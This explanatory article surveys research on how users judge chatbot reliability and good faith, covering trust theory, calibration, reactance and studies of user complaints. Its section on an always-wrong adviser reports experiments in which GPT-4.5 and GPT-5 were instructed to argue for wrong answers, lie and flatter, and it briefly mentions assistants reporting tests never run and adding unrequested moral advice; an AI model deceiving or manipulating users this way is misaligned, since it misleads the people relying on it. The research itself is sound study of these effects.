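# Trust and distrust in AI assistants: how users judge a chatbot's reliability and its respect for their choices

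## What trust in an assistant is and how it goes wrong

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a product that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to answer people's requests in conversation or carry out tasks for them. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are well-known examples. People ask them for medical explanations, contract wording, computer code and advice about their families, often because they lack the time or knowledge to work out the answer themselves. For the same reason, they often cannot tell whether the answer is correct.

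As they use an assistant, people therefore judge both whether its answers are right and whether it deals with them in good faith. Good faith here means that it acts for the purpose they stated and is open about any limit, other interest or change that affects the reply. Both judgements can be too trusting or too suspicious. People believe fluent falsehoods and reject sound advice, and they miss manipulation where it exists and suspect it where it doesn't. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers studied trust long before chatbots existed, and research on assistants borrows heavily from their work.

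### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person who trusts expects the other to do something that matters to them, and may have no way to supervise it. Users therefore need to trust a chatbot when they have something to lose, such as when they ask whether two medicines are safe together, but not when they ask for a limerick.

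Mayer and colleagues proposed that people judge trustworthiness on three grounds. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do the trusting person good, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is following principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Their main example is a mentor at work. A junior employee may hesitate to confess a mistake even to a mentor who knows the company thoroughly and has a spotless reputation, because a mentor without some personal goodwill might use the confession for the company's benefit. A kind mentor who does not know how the organisation works can damage the employee's career while trying to help. Predictability does not make up for a missing quality. If a boss always punishes the bearer of bad news, employees can predict the punishment and keep bad news to themselves.

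The concept of ability applies easily to chatbots, as long as we remember that ability is specific to a domain. An assistant that writes working software may misstate the law on tenancy deposits, and its success with software is only weak evidence that it is reliable on legal questions.

Benevolence is harder to apply to a chatbot, since it is doubtful that a language model wishes anyone well. Users can more sensibly ask whose interests shape the reply. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that people should think of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose objectives come from the organisation that deploys it, and they point to announcements about advertising in products such as ChatGPT. The comparison is too strong for many exchanges, such as those where the chatbot makes an arithmetic error that benefits no seller, but the worry behind it is consistent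 with consumer research. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) reviews work in which people scrutinise a recommendation more closely once they notice a commercial motive. It also cites a finding by Farmer and Harding (2026) that explicit signs of a profit motive can lower what people will pay for products an AI recommends, relative to human recommendations.

A chatbot's integrity depends largely on whether its conduct fits what it and its maker tell users. An assistant that reports a test it never ran lacks integrity, as does a product that answers with a different model from the one the user selected. Telling the literal truth is not enough. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, the philosophers Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) discuss a woman whose new boyfriend asks if she has seen her ex that week. She replies truthfully that the ex has been ill for a fortnight, but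 leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. On their account, an act is honest insofar as it gives the other person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. An assistant could fall short of that standard without saying anything false, by leaving out what the user needed or burying it in too much detail.

The three grounds can vary independently, so a user who meets a failure has to decide which kind it was. Mayer and colleagues observe that managers, too, may put an employee's poor work down to any of the three. Suppose a chatbot gives a vague answer about a legal form. One user may conclude that the model does not know the subject, another that the company would rather avoid liability than help, and a third that the assistant withheld the details and hid the omission. A more capable model would resolve only the first user's complaint.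 *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a coarser distinction that is often sufficient, between "competence trust", which concerns skill, and "alignment trust", which concerns the motives and commitments of the assistant or its developers.

### Trust, reliance and distrust

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what people do with an answer, such as accept it, check it or ignore it. Lee and See (2004) separate the two in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on people who work with automatic machinery, because behaviour also depends on other things, such as workload, time and the operator's confidence in their own skill. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person takes a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, so a user whose trust in a chatbot stays the same may follow its restaurant tip but look up its figure for a child's dose of paracetamol.

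People also rely on what they do not trust. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a philosophical paper, describes a climber who takes his partner's hand, despite doubting the partner's grip, because he has nothing else left to hold. A tenant who faces eviction and cannot afford a lawyer may similarly follow a chatbot's advice without trusting it, and the company's usage figures would include that tenant along with its most satisfied customers.

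Distrust is also different from low trust. Distrust is the expectation that the assistant will fail or mislead, whereas someone who has never used a chatbot may have little trust in it simply because they have no evidence either way. A run of good answers might win over the newcomer fairly quickly, but a suspicious user can dismiss the same answers as luck or bait. Lee and See put both people in one category by applying the word "distrust" to any trust that falls short of what a machine can do. Users' own accounts suggest that the two should be separated. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people search for information with chatbots, 31 participants said they distrust chatbots by default and 19 that they trust them, while 149 did not mention trust.

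### Trust that fits the system

People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See open with two accidents caused by too much trust. Pilots failed to take manual control as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also describe paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Engineers call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse.

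Lee and See recommend calibration, meaning that a person's trust should match the system's actual capability. Calibrated trust in an assistant rises and falls with the assistant's reliability and honesty. Lee and See also define two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A user who trusts a weak model about as much as an excellent one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust depends on the particular function and time. For example, a user might accept a chatbot's grammar corrections but check its legal citations, then reassess both after the company changes the model.

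People who are inclined to trust can still match their trust to a system's reliability. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) that measured complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on the complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

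Chatbots probably make the adjustment harder. Factory operators receive formal training and learn a machine's limits by watching it perform under defined conditions. Gulati and Oliver argue that chatbot users take their cues mostly from the fluency, politeness and speed of the replies, none of which guarantees accuracy. They base this argument on earlier research, not a new experiment, and call for studies to measure the gap.

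### A hundred answers

Researchers can measure reliance by comparing the answers users accept with the answers that are right. In this invented example, an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts or rejects each one.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Answer wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong answers, and the user accepted 15 of 20, or 75%. Under-reliance is rejecting right answers, and the user rejected 12 of 80, or 15%. As shares of all 100 answers, the two errors look nearly equal, at 15% and 12%, but those figures don't show that the user caught only one wrong answer in four. Counting good decisions isn't enough either. The user made 73, accepting 68 right answers and rejecting 5 wrong ones, while someone who accepted every answer without reading it would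 have made 80, with an over-reliance rate of 100%.

The table leaves out checking, which is sometimes prudent and sometimes a waste. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) define calibrated reliance as the choice with the lowest expected loss given the evidence so far. They tested language models as the trusting party, but the reasoning holds for people too. Suppose one answer in 20 is wrong and a two-minute check would always catch the error. If a missed error takes an hour to fix, the two-minute check saves three minutes on average (60 × 0.05) and is worth making. If a missed error takes ten minutes to fix, the check saves only half a minute on average, and a user who makes it every time is under-relying on the assistant. Even a very reliable source may therefore need checking when an error would be serious.

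A survey that asks people how much they trust an assistant can miss all of this. Suppose the same 100 answers are divided between programming and law, and the user estimates what share is right in each subject. In January the user knows that the assistant is better at programming. The company then makes it sound equally confident on every subject, and by March the user no longer sees a difference in reliability between the two.

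| | Answers actually right | User's estimate, January | User's estimate, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (50 answers) | 96% | 90% | 80% |
| Law (50 answers) | 64% | 60% | 80% |
| Average | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Average gap from the truth | | 5 points | 16 points |

The user's average trust has risen and now exactly equals the assistant's overall accuracy, but the typical error in the user's estimates has more than tripled. The user will now double-check sound code and accept legal answers even though more than a third of them are wrong.

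### Relying on a machine and trusting a company

Calibration deals well with accuracy but less well with the anger of people who believe an assistant has deceived them. Philosophical work on trust is more useful here, and the standard starting point is Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier observed that people can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Customers may have to keep buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves, and they may count on security guards to frighten off the poisoner. Trust, for her, is reliance on another's good will, or "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his regular habits, would have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have betrayed them.

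Baier wrote that the trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* emphasizes the second half of the phrase. An author who misses a journal's deadline lets the editor down, but one who sends the promised article to a rival journal betrays the editor, because the arrangement called for some loyalty. By that reasoning, an assistant's honest mistake should at most let a user down. "Betrayal" fits better when the user thought the assistant was on their side and it was secretly serving someone else.

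*In AI We Trust*, a paper on the ethics of AI, argues that AI cannot be trusted, only relied on. Some theories of trust require the trusted party to have emotions, and others require that it can bear responsibility; AI meets neither condition. AI does satisfy theories that define trust as a rational prediction of performance, but the paper classes such prediction as mere reliance. It also objects that talk of trustworthy AI draws responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that honesty and betrayal apply only to something that it is apt to treat as a person, and they leave open whether an AI system could ever qualify. They note that Simion and Kelp (2023) disagree, holding that an artefact's functions can give it obligations and that it is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet them. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations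 in the required sense.

Users' judgements of good faith may make sense however this dispute is settled, because they can be about the company behind the assistant, which can have motives and make and break promises. Lee and See noted that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) develops this into the view that trust in AI is trust in the people and institutions that a user deals with through it. For Baier, trusting someone means leaving something you value in their care, with some discretion over how they look after it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that developers keep this kind of discretion over an assistant's behaviour, persona and memory while users come to rely on the assistant.

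This reply is convincing for anything a company decides, such as running an undisclosed advertisement or silently changing the model. It is weaker when the chatbot produces an odd or insulting sentence that no employee wrote or foresaw. In that case the fair complaint is usually that the company was careless, and a user who takes the sentence as company policy is probably mistaken.

### Reactance

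A well-meaning person can still act in an untrustworthy way by doing more than they were trusted to do. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it, although the parents trusted him only to look after their child. People often respond to this kind of interference with what the psychologist Jack Brehm in 1966 called reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that they believed they had and now see threatened or removed. This is different from doubting someone's competence or motives. The urge is stronger when the freedom matters more and when the threat is greater. It can make the forbidden option more attractive, lead people to do it anyway or find a way round the obstacle, and turn them against whoever imposed the limit.

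Assistants often provoke reactance because they decline requests, add moral advice that nobody asked for, and change or disappear when the company decides. A user may accept that a refusal was honest and even well founded, and still resent it. Reactance also makes reliance harder to measure. A count of rejected correct answers includes both users who doubted an answer's accuracy and users who rejected it because the assistant pressed it too hard, and better evidence of accuracy would not change the second group's minds.

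## What users say when they distrust a chatbot

Researchers have asked users why they distrust chatbots or have read what they post online. Most complaints are about wrong or useless answers. Doubts about good faith are less common and often concern the company behind the chatbot.

### Complaints on Reddit

The largest collection of complaints comes from Reddit, a website made up of discussion forums. For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) downloaded about 1.9 million posts from 39 forums on AI and related technology, dating from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2025. They kept 197,618 that contained a relevant keyword and at least five words. Paid online workers then marked whether each post in a sample expressed trust, distrust, both or neither, and on what grounds, with five people judging each post. The researchers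 used 2,583 of these posts to test which language models could best label the rest.

The study classified 29% of the posts as expressing only trust, 28% only distrust, 7% both and 36% neither. It sorted distrust into seven kinds, and a post could show several.

| Kind of distrust | What it means | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Answers are inaccurate or inconsistent | 46,955 |
| Incompetence | The system can't do the task effectively | 42,068 |
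| Opaqueness | Its use of data is unclear | 28,522 |
| Deception | Its output seems dishonest or hallucinated | 17,352 |
| Dishonesty | It breaks ethical principles the user accepts | 15,820 |
| Unfamiliarity | The technology is new or strange | 10,885 |
| Malevolence | It has harmful intentions | 5,662 |

In the table, 53% of the labels are doubts about ability (unreliability and incompetence) and 30% are doubts about good faith (opaqueness, dishonesty and malevolence). Deception could belong to either group because its definition covers both lies and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model can make confidently without aiming to mislead. Even if every deception label were counted as a doubt about good faith, that group would reach only 40%. Unfamiliarity fits neither group, since it is closer to a newcomer's lack of trust than to distrust.

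The language model that assigned these labels identified complaints about performance more accurately than most moral complaints, so it may have missed some doubts about good faith. However, the split is much the same in the sample that people labelled, with 56% for ability and 28% for good faith. People also find moral complaints harder to spot. "It got the date wrong" is easy to recognise in a single post, whereas a suspicion about a company's motives may take several paragraphs to explain. The order of the smaller categories is less certain, since unfamiliarity rises from sixth place to third in a revised version of the study with 230,576 posts.

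Distrust outweighed trust just after ChatGPT's release. Trust increased relative to distrust in mid-2023, distrust jumped around OpenAI's developer conference that November, and by 2025 trust was slightly ahead. Pessianzadeh and colleagues link these swings to major releases, but monthly totals can't distinguish the effect of a release from that of other news. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board also dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman.

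Unreliability and incompetence remained the main kinds of distrust throughout. Opaqueness and deception rose modestly, while dishonesty and malevolence stayed rare. Models became a good deal more accurate over the period, but users may have responded by giving them harder work.

Most posters, whether they trusted AI or not, based their view on their own use of it. Far fewer cited their perceptions of the companies, but this reason appeared more often in posts expressing distrust than in posts expressing trust.

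### After a false answer

Hallucinations often don't destroy users' trust, even if inaccuracy is the main complaint. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who had used a chatbot, about two thirds said they had encountered a hallucination. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said it was unchanged, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one.

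People who describe their trust as "unchanged" can be very different. One respondent had been sceptical from the beginning, so a false answer was no surprise, and they may have been right not to change their level of trust. Another usually got good answers and still put their trust at 90–95%, but they might have noticed few of the errors.

Some of those who lost a lot of trust had started with high expectations. One recalled thinking "almost naively" that ChatGPT would probably answer everything correctly. At least two others seem to have lost trust while filling in the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. "Now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure," one wrote. Some of the 31% therefore reflects what people learned from the survey rather than from ordinary use.

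One respondent went back to Google for information, and another used ChatGPT just as much but with more suspicion. Among respondents, 38% said they always verified answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. Those who checked selectively often decided based on how much was at stake, verifying answers for a university essay, for example, but not trivia.

Ryser and colleagues conclude that users calibrate their trust, but their evidence shows only that users say they are more careful when an error would matter. That is sensible, but calibration also requires trust to follow accuracy, and the survey did not test whether the answers people accepted were right. Some respondents said that they always verified answers, then said that they accepted the chatbot's summaries without question. The paper also cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which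 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap is a reason to doubt that 38% of users really check everything.

Most people who notice a chatbot's false answers keep using it. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States, all recruited because they reported deceptive answers. "Banal deception", a term from the media scholar Simone Natale, means output that misleads people although the machine has no intention to deceive. After noticing such answers, 54.1% of these users carried on as before, 38.6% cut back and 7.3% stopped. Because the sample excluded people who hadn't reported deceptive answers, the figures cannot show how common such answers are among users in general.

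The most common complaint, from 54% of the 220, was that ChatGPT had oversimplified. Outdated information came next at 47%, and only 16% reported fabricated stories. Oversimplified answers can be hard to catch because they may contain nothing false. Answers that mixed truth and error also caused trouble. In a later interview, one marketing manager described asking for a list of leading thinkers in the industry and getting real names alongside invented ones.

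In those follow-up interviews, nine of 12 people said that ChatGPT did not deceive intentionally. "It hasn't lied to me," said one. "I take it as incompetence." When the survey asked who was responsible for misleading output, half of the respondents chose ChatGPT's designers, 21% ChatGPT itself and 10% its users. A person can attribute a false answer to the model's lack of ability and still think that the people who made it were careless. A survey that records only "distrust of ChatGPT" would not distinguish between these two judgments.

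Errors do not always reduce trust, either. Four interviewees said they trusted ChatGPT less afterwards, but three came to trust it more as they discovered what it was useful for. These three may have been weighing a few mistakes against many time-saving answers. That is reasonable if they can recognise the mistakes. Another interviewee, a solicitor, admitted that on unfamiliar subjects he would take ChatGPT's answer as the truth.

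### Friendliness, adverts and data

Doubts about good faith were more prominent among users of My AI, a chatbot built into the messaging app Snapchat. In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) asked 27 Swedes and Norwegians aged 18 to 30 to use it as they liked for four weeks in 2024. The participants answered open-ended questions after one, two and four weeks.

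Most users found My AI helpful for everyday matters such as cooking, but many would not rely on it for facts because it gave no sources. People who used it like a search engine were disappointed more often than people who treated it as company. Users' complaints about the chatbot's ability therefore depend partly on what they thought it was for.

The manner of Snapchat's My AI made some participants suspicious. Many liked its politeness, but one called it "a system to stroke one's ego rather than something constructive". Another thought it was "pretending to be your friend but trying to figure you out", and complained that its adverts made the profit motive obvious. Nearly everyone was unsure what data it collected or how Snapchat would use that data, and many limited what they told it. A single trust score would describe these users badly, because they relied on My AI for a recipe but withheld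 personal information from it.

Participants' opinions of My AI diverged over the month. Some found it more natural to talk to and discovered new uses for it, while others grew more critical as they noticed its limits or its commercial content. Several said they would stop using it after the study because they did not trust it. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, and all the participants were young, so the proportions can't be assumed to be typical of Snapchat's users. The study does show that a chatbot can become easier to use without becoming more trusted.

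People do not always object when a chatbot serves its owner's interests. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 non-experts and showed them seven invented conversations in which a chatbot behaved badly. In one, the chatbot revealed that it had been using a person's chat history to improve itself and increase profits. Only six of the 28 called this bad behaviour, and most had mixed feelings. Some thought better of the chatbot for disclosing it, and others said the user should have known. By contrast, 25 condemned a chatbot that recommended chaos and contradiction when asked for help structuring a paper.

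The conversations differed in severity as well as subject, and the useless advice was absurd, so the responses don't show that people care more about useless advice than about their data. The comments about what the user should have known suggest that some people may sound untroubled because they already assume a technology company will exploit their data. They are not relying on the company's good will, so in Baier's terms it has no trust to betray.

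One educator complained in the interviews that she was "constantly trying to get [Microsoft] Copilot out of my grill", because the assistant kept appearing where she did not want it. This looks more like reactance than distrust, since her complaint concerns neither accuracy nor motives.

### What users' own accounts can show

These accounts are good evidence of why people distrust chatbots and how they tell those reasons apart, but not of how many people share them. Reddit's users are younger and more interested in technology than the general population, and they choose when to post. People who are content using a chatbot every day may never write about it, and neither may those who tried one once and gave up. A few prolific posters can also be counted many times. So although 28% of posts expressed distrust, the share of users who feel it could be higher or lower.

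The way researchers ask questions also affects how much distrust they find. In Banks's interviews, only about a third of participants mentioned bad behaviour when talking generally about language models and how they used them. When she asked directly how AI can be bad, all but two gave an example. The general questions missed worries that were not on people's minds, and the direct question may have brought up some that they would never have acted on.

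Users also can't report the errors they missed. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 14% did not know whether they had ever encountered a hallucination, and some of the 18% who said they had not were probably mistaken. To measure over-reliance, researchers therefore need to use answers they already know to be right or wrong.

*How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that, overall, people asked to look for faults in a chatbot rated it as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any. In the study, 254 people in the United States held 551 conversations with a chatbot to investigate whether it gave problematic or unfair responses, and flagged anything that seemed wrong. They often failed to find the problems they expected, and those who had trusted the chatbot more at the start were less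 likely to flag anything.

*Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, a University of Maryland article about the research, describes many participants as treating a session of trick questions as their own audit of the chatbot. They looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or help with crimes, and took a professional tone, quick replies and the mere presence of citations as signs of quality. A user might confirm that the chatbot would not explain how to build a bomb but miss a subtler social bias.

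Finding no fault in a chatbot is some evidence that it is sound, but how much depends on how likely the search was to reveal a fault. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has a hidden bias, and that a session of amateur questions would expose a real bias one time in ten. If the user finds nothing, the chance of bias falls only to about 47%, which doesn't justify a large gain in trust. Trusting the chatbot more after finding a problem is even harder to justify, unless the user had expected something worse.

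## An adviser that was always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested for over-reliance in four experiments, using questions with known answers. They gave people an adviser that was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and measured whether people's reliance on it came to match its accuracy. People adjusted their reliance when a screen showed them the correct answer after each conversation. Without that screen, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right all four times.

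### The questions and the adviser

The researchers wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each: 15 on physics, six on probability, five on general facts and four on logic. One was whether a helium balloon inside a car moves forwards or backwards when the car accelerates (it moves forwards). They wanted questions that people often get wrong and feel unsure about. In a trial run, 90 students answered 47% correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

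Participants first answered all 30 questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to persuade the participant of an assigned answer, build rapport and lie if lying helped. Participants did not know this, although the consent form mentioned some deception and their instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

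The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. The helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, the mixed adviser in two and the unhelpful adviser in none. In the fifth conversation, all three advisers argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched.

A hypothetical student in Experiment 1 gets the unhelpful adviser. She is confident in her answers to four questions. She is right that the balloon moves forwards and that 0.999… equals 1, but wrong that sinks drain in opposite directions in the two hemispheres and that a brimming bath will overflow when the ice floating in it melts. Her first four conversations with the adviser are about these questions. The adviser tries to talk her out of her two right answers, but agrees with the other two because they are already wrong. After each conversation, she answers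 the question again and sees the correct answer.

She is unsure about her fifth question: if someone takes a rock out of a canoe and drops it into the swimming pool, does the water level go up or down? She has said down, which is right, and the adviser argues for up. In Experiment 2, her session would be the same, except that she would never see the correct answers.

### What feedback changed

The table shows how many participants ended the fifth conversation on the adviser's side.

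| Experiment | Fifth question | Participants | Correct answers shown | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and right | 106 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and right | 97 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In Experiment 1, participants' average confidence on the fifth question was only 21% before the conversation, so some would have changed their minds anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate that someone with confidence *c* would switch by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2, or about 40% here. The switch rate with the unhelpful adviser was 61%, well above that estimate, even though participants had just seen it get four questions wrong. Across all three groups, the conversation raised average confidence on the fifth question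 from 21% to 76%, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

The first two experiments took place at different times and might have drawn different kinds of students, so Experiment 3 randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback. It also made persuasion harder by making the fifth question the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser therefore always argued for a wrong answer.

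With feedback, 67% followed the helpful adviser and 21% the unhelpful one. Based on a rough calculation from the group sizes, the true gap is between 30 and 60 points. Without feedback, 38% followed the helpful adviser and 48% the unhelpful one, but that difference is not statistically significant. By the same calculation, the true difference could be anything from a 10-point lead for the helpful adviser to a 30-point lead for the unhelpful one. The experiment therefore shows that people without feedback had not learned to avoid bad advice, not that they preferred it.

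The 67% who followed the adviser all gave up a correct answer, because the adviser had been right four times but was wrong the fifth time. Feedback protected people from the bad adviser but left them more exposed to a good adviser's first mistake, which persuaded only 38% of those who had not been shown the correct answers. The feedback had also shown people that they were wrong on two of four questions they had felt sure about. Of all the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. Someone with that record has good reason to defer to an adviser with a perfect one, and people whose trust is well calibrated will still occasionally accept an error from a source that deserves that trust.

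Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and then lose it rather than gain more. Much of the evidence fits this conclusion. In Experiment 1, where the adviser disagreed with the participant, the unhelpful adviser's success rate fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. But the helpful adviser's success rate rose from 80% to 95%. This rise and the gap between 38% and 67% in Experiment 3 suggest that people credit a chatbot for a good record when they can see it.

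### A conversation against a bare hint

Another 217 participants in Experiment 3 saw a single message from "the LLM Assistant" instead of having a conversation. The message named an answer and gave no reasons. On the last question, 17% of this group ended up with the hinted answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

Feedback also mattered for hints, with 25% following the helpful hints and 6% the unhelpful ones when they had feedback, compared with 19% and 16% when they didn't. On the main measure, Jones and colleagues found no clear sign that a good record helped a talking adviser more than it helped a bare hint. People may therefore learn whether to rely on a chatbot much as they learn whether to rely on a fuel gauge, by seeing how often it is right. The chatbot's arguments would then make it more persuasive whether or not it had earned any trust. But on a secondary measure,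 the change in participants' confidence, the gap between the helpful and unhelpful advisers was 37 points in conversation and 18 points with hints. That difference only just reached statistical significance, but it suggests the comparison with a gauge may be too simple.

### Why talking to the adviser did not expose it

People should be able to learn more from a conversation than from a one-line hint, because they can ask questions and look for contradictions. About half of the participants did ask probing questions, but this was not enough, for several reasons.

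In two of the first four conversations, participants and the unhelpful adviser agreed on a wrong answer. Because participants did not know the correct answer, those conversations looked to them like evidence that the adviser knew its subject.

In the part of Experiment 3 without feedback, participants came round to the adviser's view in 81% of early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But those who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. For example, a student who still thinks the balloon moves forwards may blame the disagreement on a hard question, or suspect that she is the one who is wrong.

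Even this limited resistance depended on people already being confident. The researchers pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record gave no clue to whether it was telling the truth. Among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, true and false arguments worked about equally well. At 90% confidence, true arguments succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than false ones. People usually consult an assistant about things they don't know, so they usually have the low confidence at which false arguments work about as well as true ones. Participants who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but only by about four points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire.

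The chatbots also seldom backed down when they had to defend a falsehood, abandoning their position in 8% of those conversations across the four experiments. Many of these retreats came in conversations about a jar of sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and is full on day 10, where the model had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5. Only GPT-4.5 backed down. GPT-5, which replaced it in Experiment 4, never did so in 702 conversations. Users may therefore have to wait longer for a better model to contradict itself.

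These results conflict with earlier research on human advisers, in which people learned who was reliable without being told the answers. Jones and colleagues cite a study from 2000 by Yaniv and Kleinberger, whose advisers estimated the dates of historical events. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is obviously ignorant, even to someone who doesn't know the exact year. An answer of "up" or "down" gives no such clue, and a chatbot can make a bad answer sound convincing with plausible reasons and confident wording. People may therefore recognize an unreliable chatbot more easily when it gives dates, prices or doses than they recognized the adviser in these experiments.

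People's stated opinions of the adviser were sometimes sounder than their decisions. In Experiment 1, 61% of participants with the unhelpful adviser followed its advice, but they then rated their willingness to follow it in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. A survey alone would have shown a healthy distrust that most of them had not acted on.

They were much worse at working out why it was wrong. On average, they rated the likelihood that the adviser had made errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer, which was the true explanation, at 5.9. So even people who know that a chatbot is unreliable may not be able to tell whether it lacks ability or has been instructed to mislead them. The difference matters because a user can work around a chatbot that is bad at physics by asking it about something else, but that does not help with one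 that is meant to mislead them.

### Which arguments worked

The researchers used another model, GPT-5.5, to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery and misleading statements were each associated with about 1.5 times the odds of success. Appealing to authority and acknowledging the participant's view before correcting it were each associated with lower odds of success. Calculations had no clear association with success.

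These are correlations, and in some of them the cause and effect may be reversed. An adviser may keep writing "I see why you'd think that" because the participant is already resisting its advice. The label for misleading statements is also not very reliable, because the two people who checked a sample often disagreed about it. The results for outright falsehoods are clearer. Chatbots made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer and 7% of those in which they argued for a right one, so participants able to check individual claims would have had many false ones to catch.

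### Chatbots against human advisers

Experiment 4 recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of the 263 people who received advice, 140 talked to GPT-5 and 123 talked to another participant with the same instructions to persuade. The advisers were either helpful or mixed, and everyone saw the correct answers.

Over all five conversations, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. In the fifth conversation, where the adviser never agreed with them at the start, the figures were about 71% and 48%. The chatbot was much more persuasive when it had a better record. In the fifth conversation, it persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers,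 the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to distinguish.

This doesn't mean that people prefer machines to people. Participants were not told which kind of adviser they had. Nearly everyone who talked to the chatbot recognised it, but those who talked to a person did no better than chance at identifying their adviser, and their guess made no significant difference to whether they were persuaded. The human advisers were also amateurs. They argued against their own first answer about half the time, and their messages were a quarter as long as the chatbot's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, against 5% for GPT-5. One said, for example, that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. Bad explanations like this may have made their correct answers less persuasive.

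The fairer conclusion is that a capable chatbot argues better than a stranger who knows no more than you do. Landrum and colleagues (2026), writing in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, found, however, that people considered licensed clinicians more credible than AI as a source of health advice, although they generally saw the AI's advice as competent. People who were sceptical of medical authority sometimes rated it more favourably.

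### When the truth arrives late or never

A programmer who runs a chatbot's code often learns within seconds whether it works. But advice about diet, savings or a career may take months or years to show its effects, and by then many other things have affected the outcome. Someone who does not get a job can rarely tell whether the chatbot's advice on the application was to blame. Some questions, such as what a friend meant by a remark, may never be settled.

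In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), participants talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes about a part of their lives, and the researchers contacted them again two to three weeks later. People had followed the advice, but their well-being had not improved. The researchers could look for an effect because they had a comparison group, who had talked to a chatbot about hobbies. An ordinary user has no comparison group, so someone who takes the advice and feels much the same two weeks later can't know how they would have felt without it.

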